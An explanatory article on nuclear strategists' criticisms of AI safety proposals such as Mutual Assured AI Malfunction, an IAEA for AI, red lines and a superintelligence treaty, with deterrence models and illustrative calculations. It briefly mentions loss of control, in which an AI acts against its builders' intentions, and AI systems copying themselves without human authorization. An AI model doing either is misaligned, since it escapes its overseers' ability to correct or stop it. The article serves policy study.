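# Nuclear strategists' and arms-control practitioners' criticisms of AI safety proposals

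## The proposals, their critics and the nuclear terms they share

Since 2023, researchers, company heads and campaigners have proposed plans for controlling advanced artificial intelligence that borrow from the history of nuclear weapons. Some expect rival states to restrain each other by threatening sabotage. Others want an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that checks civilian nuclear programs, or a treaty that bans the most dangerous systems. They worry mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across nearly all cognitive tasks. States might fight over it, or there might be a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who built or run it and they cannot readily stop it. Specialists in nuclear strategy, nonproliferation and arms control have objected that the proposers misunderstand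 deterrence, play down the risk of escalation, or overstate what inspections and treaties achieved. Some proposers reply that the specialists are judging AI policy by standards meant for nuclear weapons.

People in the AI field have themselves compared AI to nuclear weapons. In May 2023 hundreds of the field's leading figures signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk has called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, recommends *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his employees and has likened himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, according to an essay criticizing the nuclear analogy that the Azerbaijani site Minval ran in Russian.

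### The proposals

The plan that deterrence scholars have criticized most is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, described it in March 2025. The idea is that rival states will deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the sabotage could begin with spying and tampering with training data, escalate to cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and end with missile strikes on data centers, though strikes will probably be unnecessary. The three believe that the superpowers are already in this position. They want states to maintain it by making the steps of escalation clear in advance, placing data centers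 far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them.

Two years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, had made a more drastic proposal in TIME magazine. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the long computations that produce a new AI model. Governments would track every specialized chip sold and cap the computing power anyone may use for training. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, the members should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such runs. Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky later denied this, saying he meant that states should be ready to destroy the data center even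 when its owner has nuclear weapons.

The idea of an IAEA for AI came from the industry. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then three of the company's leaders, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" with power to inspect systems, demand audits and restrict deployment. Its authority would begin at a set level of capability or computing resources. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which developers must report a training run, submit it to monitoring or give it up. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have proposed similar agencies. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has instead proposed a scheme that draws on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in which only countries with adequate domestic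 regulation could own powerful AI chips.

A red line is an AI capability, behavior or use that an international agreement would forbid. Chinese and Western scientists endorsed several in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). More than 300 prominent people have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a larger campaign that asks governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. Its organizers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, endorse no particular list, but their examples include a ban on a use, giving AI nuclear launch authority, and a ban on a behavior, systems copying themselves without human authorization. They suggest that a technical body modeled on the IAEA could check compliance.

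The most restrictive plan is a treaty that would halt work toward superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), all of MIRI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and ban research that brings superintelligence closer, while leaving today's safe applications in use. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. A month before their paper, the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it.

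These plans compete with one another. Hendrycks and his co-authors dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would stop, and because each side would assume the other was cheating on a treaty without verification. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) later softened the contrast between deterrence and treaties by arguing that the threat of sabotage gives wary states a motive to accept inspection, so deterrence can grow into an enforceable agreement. Hendrycks has also signed the call for red lines.

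### The critics

The nuclear specialists in the dispute include scholars of deterrence, former negotiators, and experts in safeguards and treaty inspection. The Federation of American Scientists published the findings of an expert meeting on what the nuclear age can teach about AI (FAS 2026), with background papers by Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Austin Long, a nuclear policy fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, has criticized MAIM at length with several colleagues. Hendrycks and his co-authors present their paper on MAIM as an exercise in "thinking about the unthinkable", a phrase of Herman Kahn's, who made his name as a strategist at RAND.

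The critics object to different things. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz reject the analogy itself, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology and nuclear technology is not. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers and published his own reply to critics there.) *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack risks repeating the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), by Panda and James McKeon, is more sympathetic to the analogy. It calls the analogy troubled but argues that it gives useful guidance in some areas, including verification, because Panda and McKeon expect AI researchers to have the same trouble turning good technical work into diplomatic agreements and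 lasting institutions.

The debate does not divide neatly between AI specialists and nuclear specialists, so a critic's profession is a poor guide to whether an objection is sound. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, doubt that MAIM could work as nuclear deterrence has worked. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that sabotage would harm a determined rival too little to deter it, and Rehman's group of strategists makes much the same point. Abecassis also co-wrote the treaty to halt superintelligence, so he advocates one borrowed plan while criticizing another. Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which verifies the chemical weapons ban, signed the call for red lines.

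### Deterrence and attack

Most of the argument over MAIM depends on a few terms from nuclear strategy, which the AI literature does not always use as strategists do.

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening retaliation. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration warned that it might answer Soviet aggression with nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The threat was meant to convince Soviet leaders that invading West Germany would bring them more harm than gain, though it did nothing to physically block their army. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. When the US Army placed interceptor missiles near the missile silos of North Dakota in the 1970s, it hoped to make Soviet planners doubt that an attack would destroy the silos. MAIM leans toward denial, because a state that wrecks a rival's training run keeps the rival from getting what it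 wanted. It becomes punishment near the top of the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and his co-authors sketch, where states threaten assets unrelated to AI.

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the most extreme form of deterrence by punishment. It exists when each of two nuclear powers could destroy the other even after suffering the heaviest first strike the other can deliver, so neither gains by striking first. It depends on a survivable second strike, meaning retaliatory forces that an attacker cannot eliminate. The usual example is a ballistic-missile submarine on patrol, which an attacker cannot find. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide missile defenses, partly to preserve this mutual vulnerability. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the treaty as the precedent for an understanding that nobody will bury or armor data centers.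 How far MAIM otherwise resembles MAD is disputed, and Hendrycks and Khoja now describe the parallel as a teaching device. They argue that MAIM needs no second strike because the saboteur acts before the rival's project is finished, without having to wait for an attack.

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining a future capability, while a pre-emptive attack is meant to counter an assault that the attacker believes is imminent. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered a preventive attack to cripple China's nuclear program before it produced a bomb. The American nuclear war plan of the same period included a pre-emptive option, under which bombers and missiles would go first if Washington had warning that the Soviet Union was about to strike. Pre-emption has a much better claim to self-defense because it relies on evidence about the next hours or days, rather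 than a forecast, perhaps years ahead, of what the rival will be able and willing to do.

The writings on MAIM switch between these terms. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses "preventive sabotage" in its abstract. The companion article, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, uses "preemptive sabotage" and later says that a destabilizing project will "provoke retaliation". Hendrycks and Khoja write of preemption and deny that MAIM depends on retaliation. By the strategist's definitions, sabotage of an unfinished AI project is ordinarily preventive, because it targets a capability when no attack is under way. The distinction matters because Hendrycks and Khoja defend the threat of sabotage as self-defense against an imminent danger.

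Hendrycks and his co-authors think the danger is imminent because of first-mover advantage, the lasting gain that the first state to build a technology is expected to enjoy. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only about four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb. They think AI could be different if a state handed AI research over to AI systems, which would then design their own successors at machine speed. The leader's advantage might last for years or indefinitely, and a rival's last chance to act would come before the project was complete. If they are right about both the speed and the permanence, the gap between acquiring the capability and using it shrinks, and prevention begins to look like pre-emption. Otherwise, calling it pre-emption only makes prevention sound more respectable.

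The term "red line" is also ambiguous. Hendrycks and Khoja use "redline" for a development in a rival's AI program that would prompt sabotage, while the campaign for red lines uses the term for something that states have agreed to forbid. A state can announce the first kind alone and may even prefer to leave it vague, but the second kind exists only if several states accept it. "Trigger" is a better word for the act or capability that would provoke a threatened attack, with "red line" reserved for the prohibition.

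### Safeguards and verification

Plans for an agency or a treaty draw on another part of nuclear history, where one word again covers two practices. Panda and McKeon distinguish them by whose conduct is being checked and for whom.

Safeguards are the IAEA's accounting and inspection of civilian nuclear material, meant to detect its diversion to weapons. At Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, for instance, the agency's task is to make sure that plutonium separated from spent reactor fuel stays in the civilian program. Panda and McKeon think of this as verification inside a state. Arms-control verification works between states, as parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. Its form varies by treaty. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites, which Panda and McKeon consider extremely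 intrusive. The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by contrast, is designed to detect explosions from a distance.

States have also taken modest steps, called confidence-building measures, that lower the risk of misjudgment without limiting capabilities. The classic example, which involves no inspection, is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. Several of the specialists who doubt the more ambitious AI treaties would start with something of this size.

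### Sorting the objections

When a specialist charges that an AI proposal misreads nuclear history, a useful question is what would make the objection go away.

An objection exposes an expertise gap when it identifies an error the proposers would have avoided if they had known the record of nuclear strategy and arms control as well as a specialist does. Such errors are embarrassing but easy to fix. The proposers can redraft, or consult someone who has negotiated a treaty, and the core of the plan may well survive.

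Other objections rest on a disanalogy, a difference between AI and nuclear weapons that stops a nuclear lesson from carrying over. The essay in Minval lists several. Inspectors can track and count nuclear material far more easily than the ingredients of AI, and states built the bomb and keep it under tight control, whereas private companies build most AI under commercial pressure. Knowing more about nuclear treaties or the IAEA would not help proposers answer these objections, but evidence about chips, data centers and models would.

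Specialists may also raise objections that are sound about missiles but overlook a fact about AI. Loss of control is the most likely source of such gaps. A nuclear weapon can go off by accident, but it does not pursue ends of its own, so strategists have had little reason to ask what a state should do about a rival whose project might escape the rival's control. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even an ally would have reason for alarm in that case. An appeal to what is special about AI needs evidence, though, because "AI is different" can be used to answer any historical objection, good or bad.

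Panda and McKeon complain that AI writers often seem to treat safeguards and arms-control verification as interchangeable. The organizers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, for example, want a treaty that would bind rival powers, and they look to a body modeled on the IAEA to verify it. But the IAEA's main work is to check that civilian material stays civilian, and the five states that the NPT recognizes as nuclear-armed accept its inspections only at facilities they choose to offer. Washington and Moscow sent their own inspectors to count each other's missiles rather than asking the IAEA to do it. Drafters who knew this would probably model the American and Chinese part of the bargain on the INF Treaty and keep the IAEA model for countries with smaller programs. Most of the complaint therefore points to an expertise gap that drafters could close by rewriting a few paragraphs.

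IAEA-style inspection of civilian sites and arms-control inspection between rivals are harder to keep apart for AI than for nuclear technology. The two nuclear practices could develop separately because civilian reactors and missile factories are different places. But a single data center can run a consumer chatbot one week and train a forbidden model the next, on the same chips, and Hendrycks and his co-authors already worry about how a state would tell destabilizing projects from everyday services. Whoever checks a red line between the United States and China will have to go into commercial buildings, as the IAEA does, and report to a suspicious rival, as arms-control inspectors do. The writers who blur the two practices may not have had this difference in mind.

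## Deterrence theory and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The argument for MAIM starts from what a government would have to fear if only its rival had superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare that rival's advantage to the Conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. The rival could use its AI systems to design drones, cyberweapons and missile defenses, and might find a way around nuclear deterrence altogether. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize pace more than any one weapon, because the leading state would keep producing breakthroughs faster than its rivals. They remark that American promises to use the technology peacefully would not reassure Russia. Rivals would also have to fear that the leading state might lose control of its system.

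Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would matter little if the leading states stayed close in AI capability. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind the United States and doubt that either will pull far ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the gap could widen quickly once one side has AI systems do all its AI research, a step they call an "intelligence recursion". If such systems could do a decade's research in a year, as Sam Altman has speculated, a head start of a few months would become a large difference in capability. The proposers therefore treat a recursion as the clearest bid for dominance and expect rivals to interfere while it is under way.

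The interference would escalate from spying to cyberattacks to missile strikes. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that escalating one step at a time gives the target a chance to back down and lets an attacker find out whether a covert method works before trying something worse. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, extends this sequence to the assassination of leading researchers, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the continental United States. He thinks China would be much less likely to use the later measures than the earlier ones.

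If each side expects the other to respond this way, neither should begin. The proposal's stabilizing measures, such as announcing the steps of escalation and placing data centers far from cities, would keep that expectation accurate and limit the damage when deterrence fails. Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from a consumer service. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give each state leverage to demand them.

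Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is partly a forecast that governments will sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, or threaten to, whether or not anyone advises it. It is also a recommendation that they keep their AI projects exposed to one another and build rules around that exposure. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the original paper blurs the two. A commenter defending the paper below their article conceded that it could have been clearer. The commenter said that AI projects are easy to watch and cripple today because they need vast concentrations of computing power. In the commenter's view, states should preserve that vulnerability even after technology stops guaranteeing it, perhaps by agreeing to keep their computing centralized.

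So far there is little evidence for the forecast. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr finds that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. By most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. MIRI asks why nobody has yet observed threats or sabotage beyond export controls if states have such strong reasons to interfere. Proponents could answer that no state has started an intelligence recursion, so there is nothing yet to sabotage. That is a fair defense, but it makes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction a prediction about a future crisis rather than a description of the present. The recommendation could still be good advice if the forecast is wrong, but following it would then be riskier, since a state that left its data centers exposed would be relying on its rivals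 to show restraint, which they might not do.

### Recognizing the trigger and detecting it in time

MIRI tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawing on works such as Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*. Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, had co-written a critique of MAIM a month earlier, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), so the AI researchers and the strategists were working from much the same theory. Most of their objections concern four conditions: the racing state must be able to recognize the trigger, its rival must detect the trigger in time, the rival must be willing to attack, and the attack must work.

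In nuclear deterrence the usual trigger is a missile launch, which is hard to mistake for anything else. Wildeford and Delaney argue that progress toward superintelligence has no comparable moment. A state can advance by "salami slicing", taking steps so small that no single one justifies a war. MIRI finds the same weakness in recursion, the trigger Hendrycks has proposed. AI systems already help AI researchers and will help more as they improve, so they will approach full autonomy gradually. A state that waits for full autonomy before acting has almost no margin for error. An earlier trigger would be hard to separate from commercial AI development, because a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and they often extend a model's abilities after its main training.

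Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is distinct enough to serve as a trigger. If a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were engineering the next generation without human help, they say, disruption would clearly be warranted. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Delaney's example is Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has published exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some triggers are too vague to help. If a state threatened to attack when a rival reached "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI), the rival would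 not know what to avoid.

MAIM's defenders are right that critics should not demand a precision that deterrence often does without. But after a blackout or an airspace violation, both sides know that something has happened, and the only doubt is how the victim will respond. In a recursion, where AI systems take over AI research, even the racing state might be unable to say when its human researchers stopped mattering. A government can deter while leaving its response vague, but deterrence is harder when the forbidden act is vague too. Better knowledge of nuclear doctrine would not remove this objection, because it rests on a difference between the two cases.

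Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across different fields, so that no single moment would offer a chance of absolute dominance. If he is right, MAIM has no trigger, but states also have much less to fear. The troubling case is an intermediate one, in which each step looks small from outside but the steps compound faster than a foreign government can react.

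In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies may watch the wrong things. Chips, data centers and computing power are relatively easy to track, but a better algorithm can matter as much as a larger data center. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. A government that watches chips might see China stockpiling them for a national cloud service, conclude that China was racing to build superintelligence, and sabotage a harmless project. It might also miss a new kind of model and find out too late.

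Arnold also doubts that spying could keep up with a sudden breakthrough, or with at least a dozen American laboratories developing advanced models. China probably has the easier task for now, because security at the American laboratories is lax, while the leading Chinese firms work closely with a state whose counterintelligence faces few restrictions. A spy who can tell how far a rival has progressed may also be able to steal its work, so the rival has good reason to treat surveillance as part of the race.

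Hendrycks and Khoja consider much of this a complaint about the race for superintelligence rather than about MAIM, since poor visibility would push frightened states toward early attacks even if nobody had proposed a deterrence framework. They add that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act, though MIRI notes that others think it could happen too quickly for anyone to respond. The data centers involved are too large and hot to bury easily, and states could later add inspections and ways to verify where chips are.

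The first of these replies is a fair defense of MAIM as a diagnosis but a weaker defense of it as a remedy, because the remedy depends on inspections that do not yet exist. MIRI calls the reasoning circular because a state needs a credible threat to obtain transparency, but needs transparency to see whether the threat has been triggered. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something visible, such as ordinary data centers or assets unrelated to AI, but MIRI knows of no precedent for that and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

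Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to start with espionage and move to inspection later. This is more plausible, but it works only while the laboratories remain easy to penetrate. As Delaney points out, a government that prefers MAIM to racing should therefore forgo the strongest cybersecurity so that its rivals can see what it is doing. Yet Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and a laboratory that Chinese intelligence can enter may be open to others too. The defender of the paper who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article treats theft by a rival state as almost a benefit, because a stolen model narrows the gap between the two powers. That addresses the worry about dominance but not the worry about terrorists.

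### The will to attack and the effect of an attack

Even a state that detects a recursion may decide not to act. Wildeford and Delaney consider this the largest problem with MAIM's threats, because the victim can deter sabotage with threats of its own. They read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as warning that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might provoke a nuclear response. A Chinese leader might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Governments also regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data center as outrageous. According to Mazarr, the RAND strategists doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

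Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change. They note that few people in 1930 could have imagined that states would come to rely on mutual assured destruction. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it when much less is at stake, so the lower rungs of the escalation ladder require no change of doctrine. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these critics mistake self-defense for aggression, because the coercive party is the state that seeks total dominance.

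The moral argument has some force, but a threat can be justified and still not be credible. Hendrycks and Khoja's example of the power grid also weakens their case. If a vague nuclear threat has kept rivals from attacking American electricity supplies, it should also discourage China from the cyberattacks on power plants in the middle of the MAIM ladder. The measures a state would take most readily are probably the least damaging. Delaney makes one exception, saying that an attack on American AI infrastructure would seem much less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

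Critics also dispute how much damage sabotage would do. MIRI points out that developers monitor a model closely during its main training, so they would probably notice tampering and could go back to a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. A worm aimed at AI chips would encounter several makes of hardware and several operators, who could switch off the power. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state can rebuild a destroyed data center or move the training elsewhere. Mazarr goes furthest, maintaining that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

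Hendrycks and Khoja reply that advanced AI depends on hardware worth billions of dollars and on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Protecting all of it would take so much time and money that the racing state would become less competitive. They also argue that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. Sabotage would slow the rival and push it toward less dangerous methods than recursion. If the rival ignored the pressure and fortified its data centers, other states would at least know its intentions. Delaney writes that a government that suspected its own model contained hidden malicious code might hesitate to use the model in weapons.

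Some of this disagreement comes from different measures of success. Mazarr considers an entire national industry, while Hendrycks and Khoja consider one project at its most vulnerable stage, so they could both be right about the number of targets. MIRI objects that sabotage would only delay a rival. But if China attacks because it is six months behind, a six-month delay lets it catch up. Delay is worth more to the saboteur than MIRI allows, provided the saboteur can repeat it and the victim does not respond in kind. MIRI would rather set the trigger much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. States could monitor and attack those more easily, but this would postpone some of AI's benefits.

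### Why denial weakens the comparison with mutual assured destruction

These doubts matter because MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, so the threat is only as strong as the racer's belief that the sabotage will succeed. Citing the deterrence literature, MIRI reports that denial, when credible, tends to be more stable and less likely to escalate than punishment, but that it may be too weak to deter unless failure is almost certain. If sabotage is unreliable, a state can strengthen the threat by extending it to assets unrelated to AI, but this also increases the risk of war.

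Mutual assured destruction avoids this difficulty because retaliation does not have to stop the attack, and the threat does not expire if the other side waits. Under MAIM, a saboteur has to act before the rival finishes its project because, according to Mazarr, a state that completed superintelligence first could prevent the attack altogether. This gives a worried government a reason to act early on poor evidence. Rehman and colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and Mazarr now argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War by making the first strike its normal instrument.

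The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is also a weak precedent for leaving data centers unprotected. Leaving a data center exposed makes an attack more attractive because destroying it removes the danger that worries the attacker, whereas destroying an exposed city would not have protected the attacker from retaliation. Mazarr would therefore protect and disperse the data centers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors resilience.

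Hendrycks and Khoja say it is unhelpful to judge MAIM by the assumptions behind mutual assured destruction, several of which never fully held even for nuclear weapons. They now compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. This comparison is better because both involve attacking an unfinished capability. The original paper had described "a dynamic similar to nuclear Mutual Assured Destruction", so this part of the criticism exposed a gap in the proposers' expertise, which they have mostly closed by changing the analogy. But under the new analogy, the long nuclear peace no longer counts as evidence that MAIM would be stable.

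The nuclear fear of a first-strike spiral applies less well to AI projects than the critics suppose. In the spiral Arnold describes, each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first. Between nuclear powers, a first strike might at least destroy some of the missiles the other side would fire back. Sabotaging a rival's data center leaves its hackers and missiles intact and gives it a new reason to use them. To protect its own AI project by striking first, a state would have to attack the rival's armed forces, which is a much larger decision.

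A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether the threat is denial or punishment. Suppose a state gains G if it races and succeeds, loses C if sabotage stops it, and neither gains nor loses by holding back. If sabotage succeeds with probability q, racing is worth (1 − q)G − qC. The state is deterred when this value is negative, which happens when q exceeds G/(G + C).

Let G be 10. If sabotage would only waste the project's hardware and time, C might be 5, and q would have to exceed 0.67 to deter the racer. If sabotage would also bring wider punishment, C might be 30, and q would only have to exceed 0.25. Suppose the rival detects the project in time with probability 0.7, attacks with probability 0.8 if it detects the project, and succeeds with probability 0.7 if it attacks. Multiplying these gives a q of about 0.39, which is enough to deter the racer when C is 30 but far too low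 when C is 5. For q to reach 0.67 with three equal probabilities, each would have to be about 0.87.

The calculation overstates MAIM's deterrent effect because it assumes that a racer loses nothing by holding back. Rehman and colleagues objected that giving up an AI program would involve "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". If a racer that holds back loses L, perhaps because it fears that its rival will go ahead, the threshold becomes (G + L)/(G + C). When L equals C, as their objection implies, the threshold is 1, and no uncertain threat can deter. Mistaken attacks also raise the threshold. If a state that holds back still suffers sabotage with probability f, the threshold is (G + fC)/(G + C).

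| Illustrative case, with G = 10 | q needed | q available | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage costs the racer 5 | 0.67 | 0.39 | No |
| Sabotage costs the racer 30 | 0.25 | 0.39 | Yes |
| Cost of 30, but the will to attack falls to 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | No |
| Cost of 30, and holding back costs 10 | 0.50 | 0.39 | No |
| Cost of 30, and one restrained state in five suffers sabotage anyway | 0.40 | 0.39 | No |

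The third case is probably the most important, since a government that would readily tamper with a training run may hesitate to start a wider war. A harsher threat raises C but is likely to lower q. The fourth case suggests that if both countries slow down together, each loses less by holding back, and a moderate threat can deter again. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will mature into an agreement. Without some such assurance, the threat has to be implausibly reliable to work.

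### Delaney's estimate

Delaney has tried to estimate the probability that MAIM is correct as a forecast. He assumes that the United States leads and China sabotages, and he reduces the argument to three premises. First, China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party falls or the country ceases to be a great power. Second, if China expects this, it acts against American AI projects. Third, if both of these hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

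He gives the first premise about 70 percent, because he expects China to follow AI closely but thinks its establishment may find talk of total dominance too speculative. He gives the second about 60 percent. The strategic logic seems strong to him, but leaders and institutions would find it hard to begin such an attack. He also gives the third about 60 percent, because he believes a determined China could do real damage without nuclear weapons and the United States would badly want to avoid a major war. Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent.

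Delaney can multiply his three probabilities even if the premises are not "largely independent", as he describes them, because he states the second and third as conditional on what comes before. Independence would matter only if the three figures were separate, unconditional estimates. The figures alone would then allow a joint probability anywhere from zero to 60 percent, depending on how strongly the premises tend to be true together. Delaney himself notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. That connection would make the second and third premises tend to be true or false together, so multiplying unconditional estimates would tend to give too low a probability.

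The definition of the second premise is a bigger problem than the multiplication. Delaney counts the premise as true only if Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months. But if the threat alone persuaded the United States not to race, China would have no reason to attack, and the premise would be false even though deterrence had worked. His conclusion covers threats as well as attacks, so the 25 percent estimate probably leaves out some of the cases that Hendrycks and his co-authors most want.

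The same figures also imply about a 17 percent chance that China carries out damaging attacks and the United States does not yield. Delaney does not calculate this probability, which combines a 42 percent chance that China expects disempowerment and acts on it with a 40 percent chance that the United States then refuses to back down. Some such conflicts would end in a negotiated pause after further fighting, and others in a wider war. Delaney accepts that reasonable people will disagree about whether to encourage MAIM, depending on how bad they think a nuclear war would be, how likely they think it is that researchers can make superintelligence safe without a long delay, and how they feel about sharing the future with China.

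## Theories of how an AI race could lead to war

Delaney's estimate starts from what China expects to happen if the United States alone builds superintelligence. Political scientists use the commitment problem to explain how such an expectation can lead to war between governments that would both prefer peace. A declining state may fight now because its rising rival cannot credibly promise restraint later, when it will be stronger. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, gave the idea its standard form in 1995.

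Suppose two states divide something worth 100 a year. If they fought today, each could expect 50 a year, minus 10 for the damage, so both would prefer a peaceful split of 45 for the declining state and 55 for the rising one. Now suppose that a breakthrough next year will strengthen the rising state so much that the declining state could expect only 15 a year from a war, or 5 after the damage. The rising state could then cut its rival's share to 5, and the rival would gain nothing by resisting. Both governments can foresee this. Even if the declining state received the whole 100 in the first year, it would collect only 145 over ten years of peace, compared with 400 if it fought at once. The rising state would be willing to promise 45 a year permanently, but nobody could enforce that promise.

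The declining state may reason this way even if the breakthrough would change little. Suppose it assigns probability b to the collapse in its position and otherwise expects the bargain of 45 to hold. Leaving aside the first year, peace is worth 45 − 40b a year, and war looks better once b exceeds one in eight. If war cost each side 45 rather than 10, b would have to exceed eight in nine. If war cost more than 50, the state would prefer peace whatever it believed about the breakthrough.

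The risk of such a war therefore depends on how likely leaders think a decisive breakthrough is, how far their country would fall after one, and what they would lose by attacking. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains conflicting views on all three.

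### How long a lead would last

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* goes further and treats the winner's monopoly as almost permanent. On that view, each government might release a system it knows to be unsafe just to stop the other from reaching superintelligence first. A study that RAND publicized in December 2025 compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side speeds up for fear that the other will. The commitment problem explains why the loser of such a race might fight.

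Other specialists expect the lead to be small or brief. In the volume's last chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say they think the major powers will reach each milestone at nearly the same time, and that a leader would be too unsure of its advantage to attempt anything dramatic. Fearon emphasizes the delay between an idea and its use. An AI system might design a superb drone swarm, but someone would still have to build the factories, train the units and settle thousands of small disputes about how to organize them. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that the benefits of AI will arrive over years and will come with accidents, some of them expensive. A country that adopts advanced AI later but handles the accidents better might overtake the first adopter.

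These arguments will not prevent a war if leaders believe otherwise. Karl Mueller of RAND, who criticized MAIM with Rehman, argues in his chapter that stability depends more on what decision-makers expect than on how quickly AGI arrives or what it does for the country that has it. In a RAND exercise, *Infinite Potential*, how seriously players took destabilizing options likewise depended on their view of the first-mover advantage. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI while its rival is nervous. He concedes that Washington has little control over this, because AI companies attract investment by making large claims.

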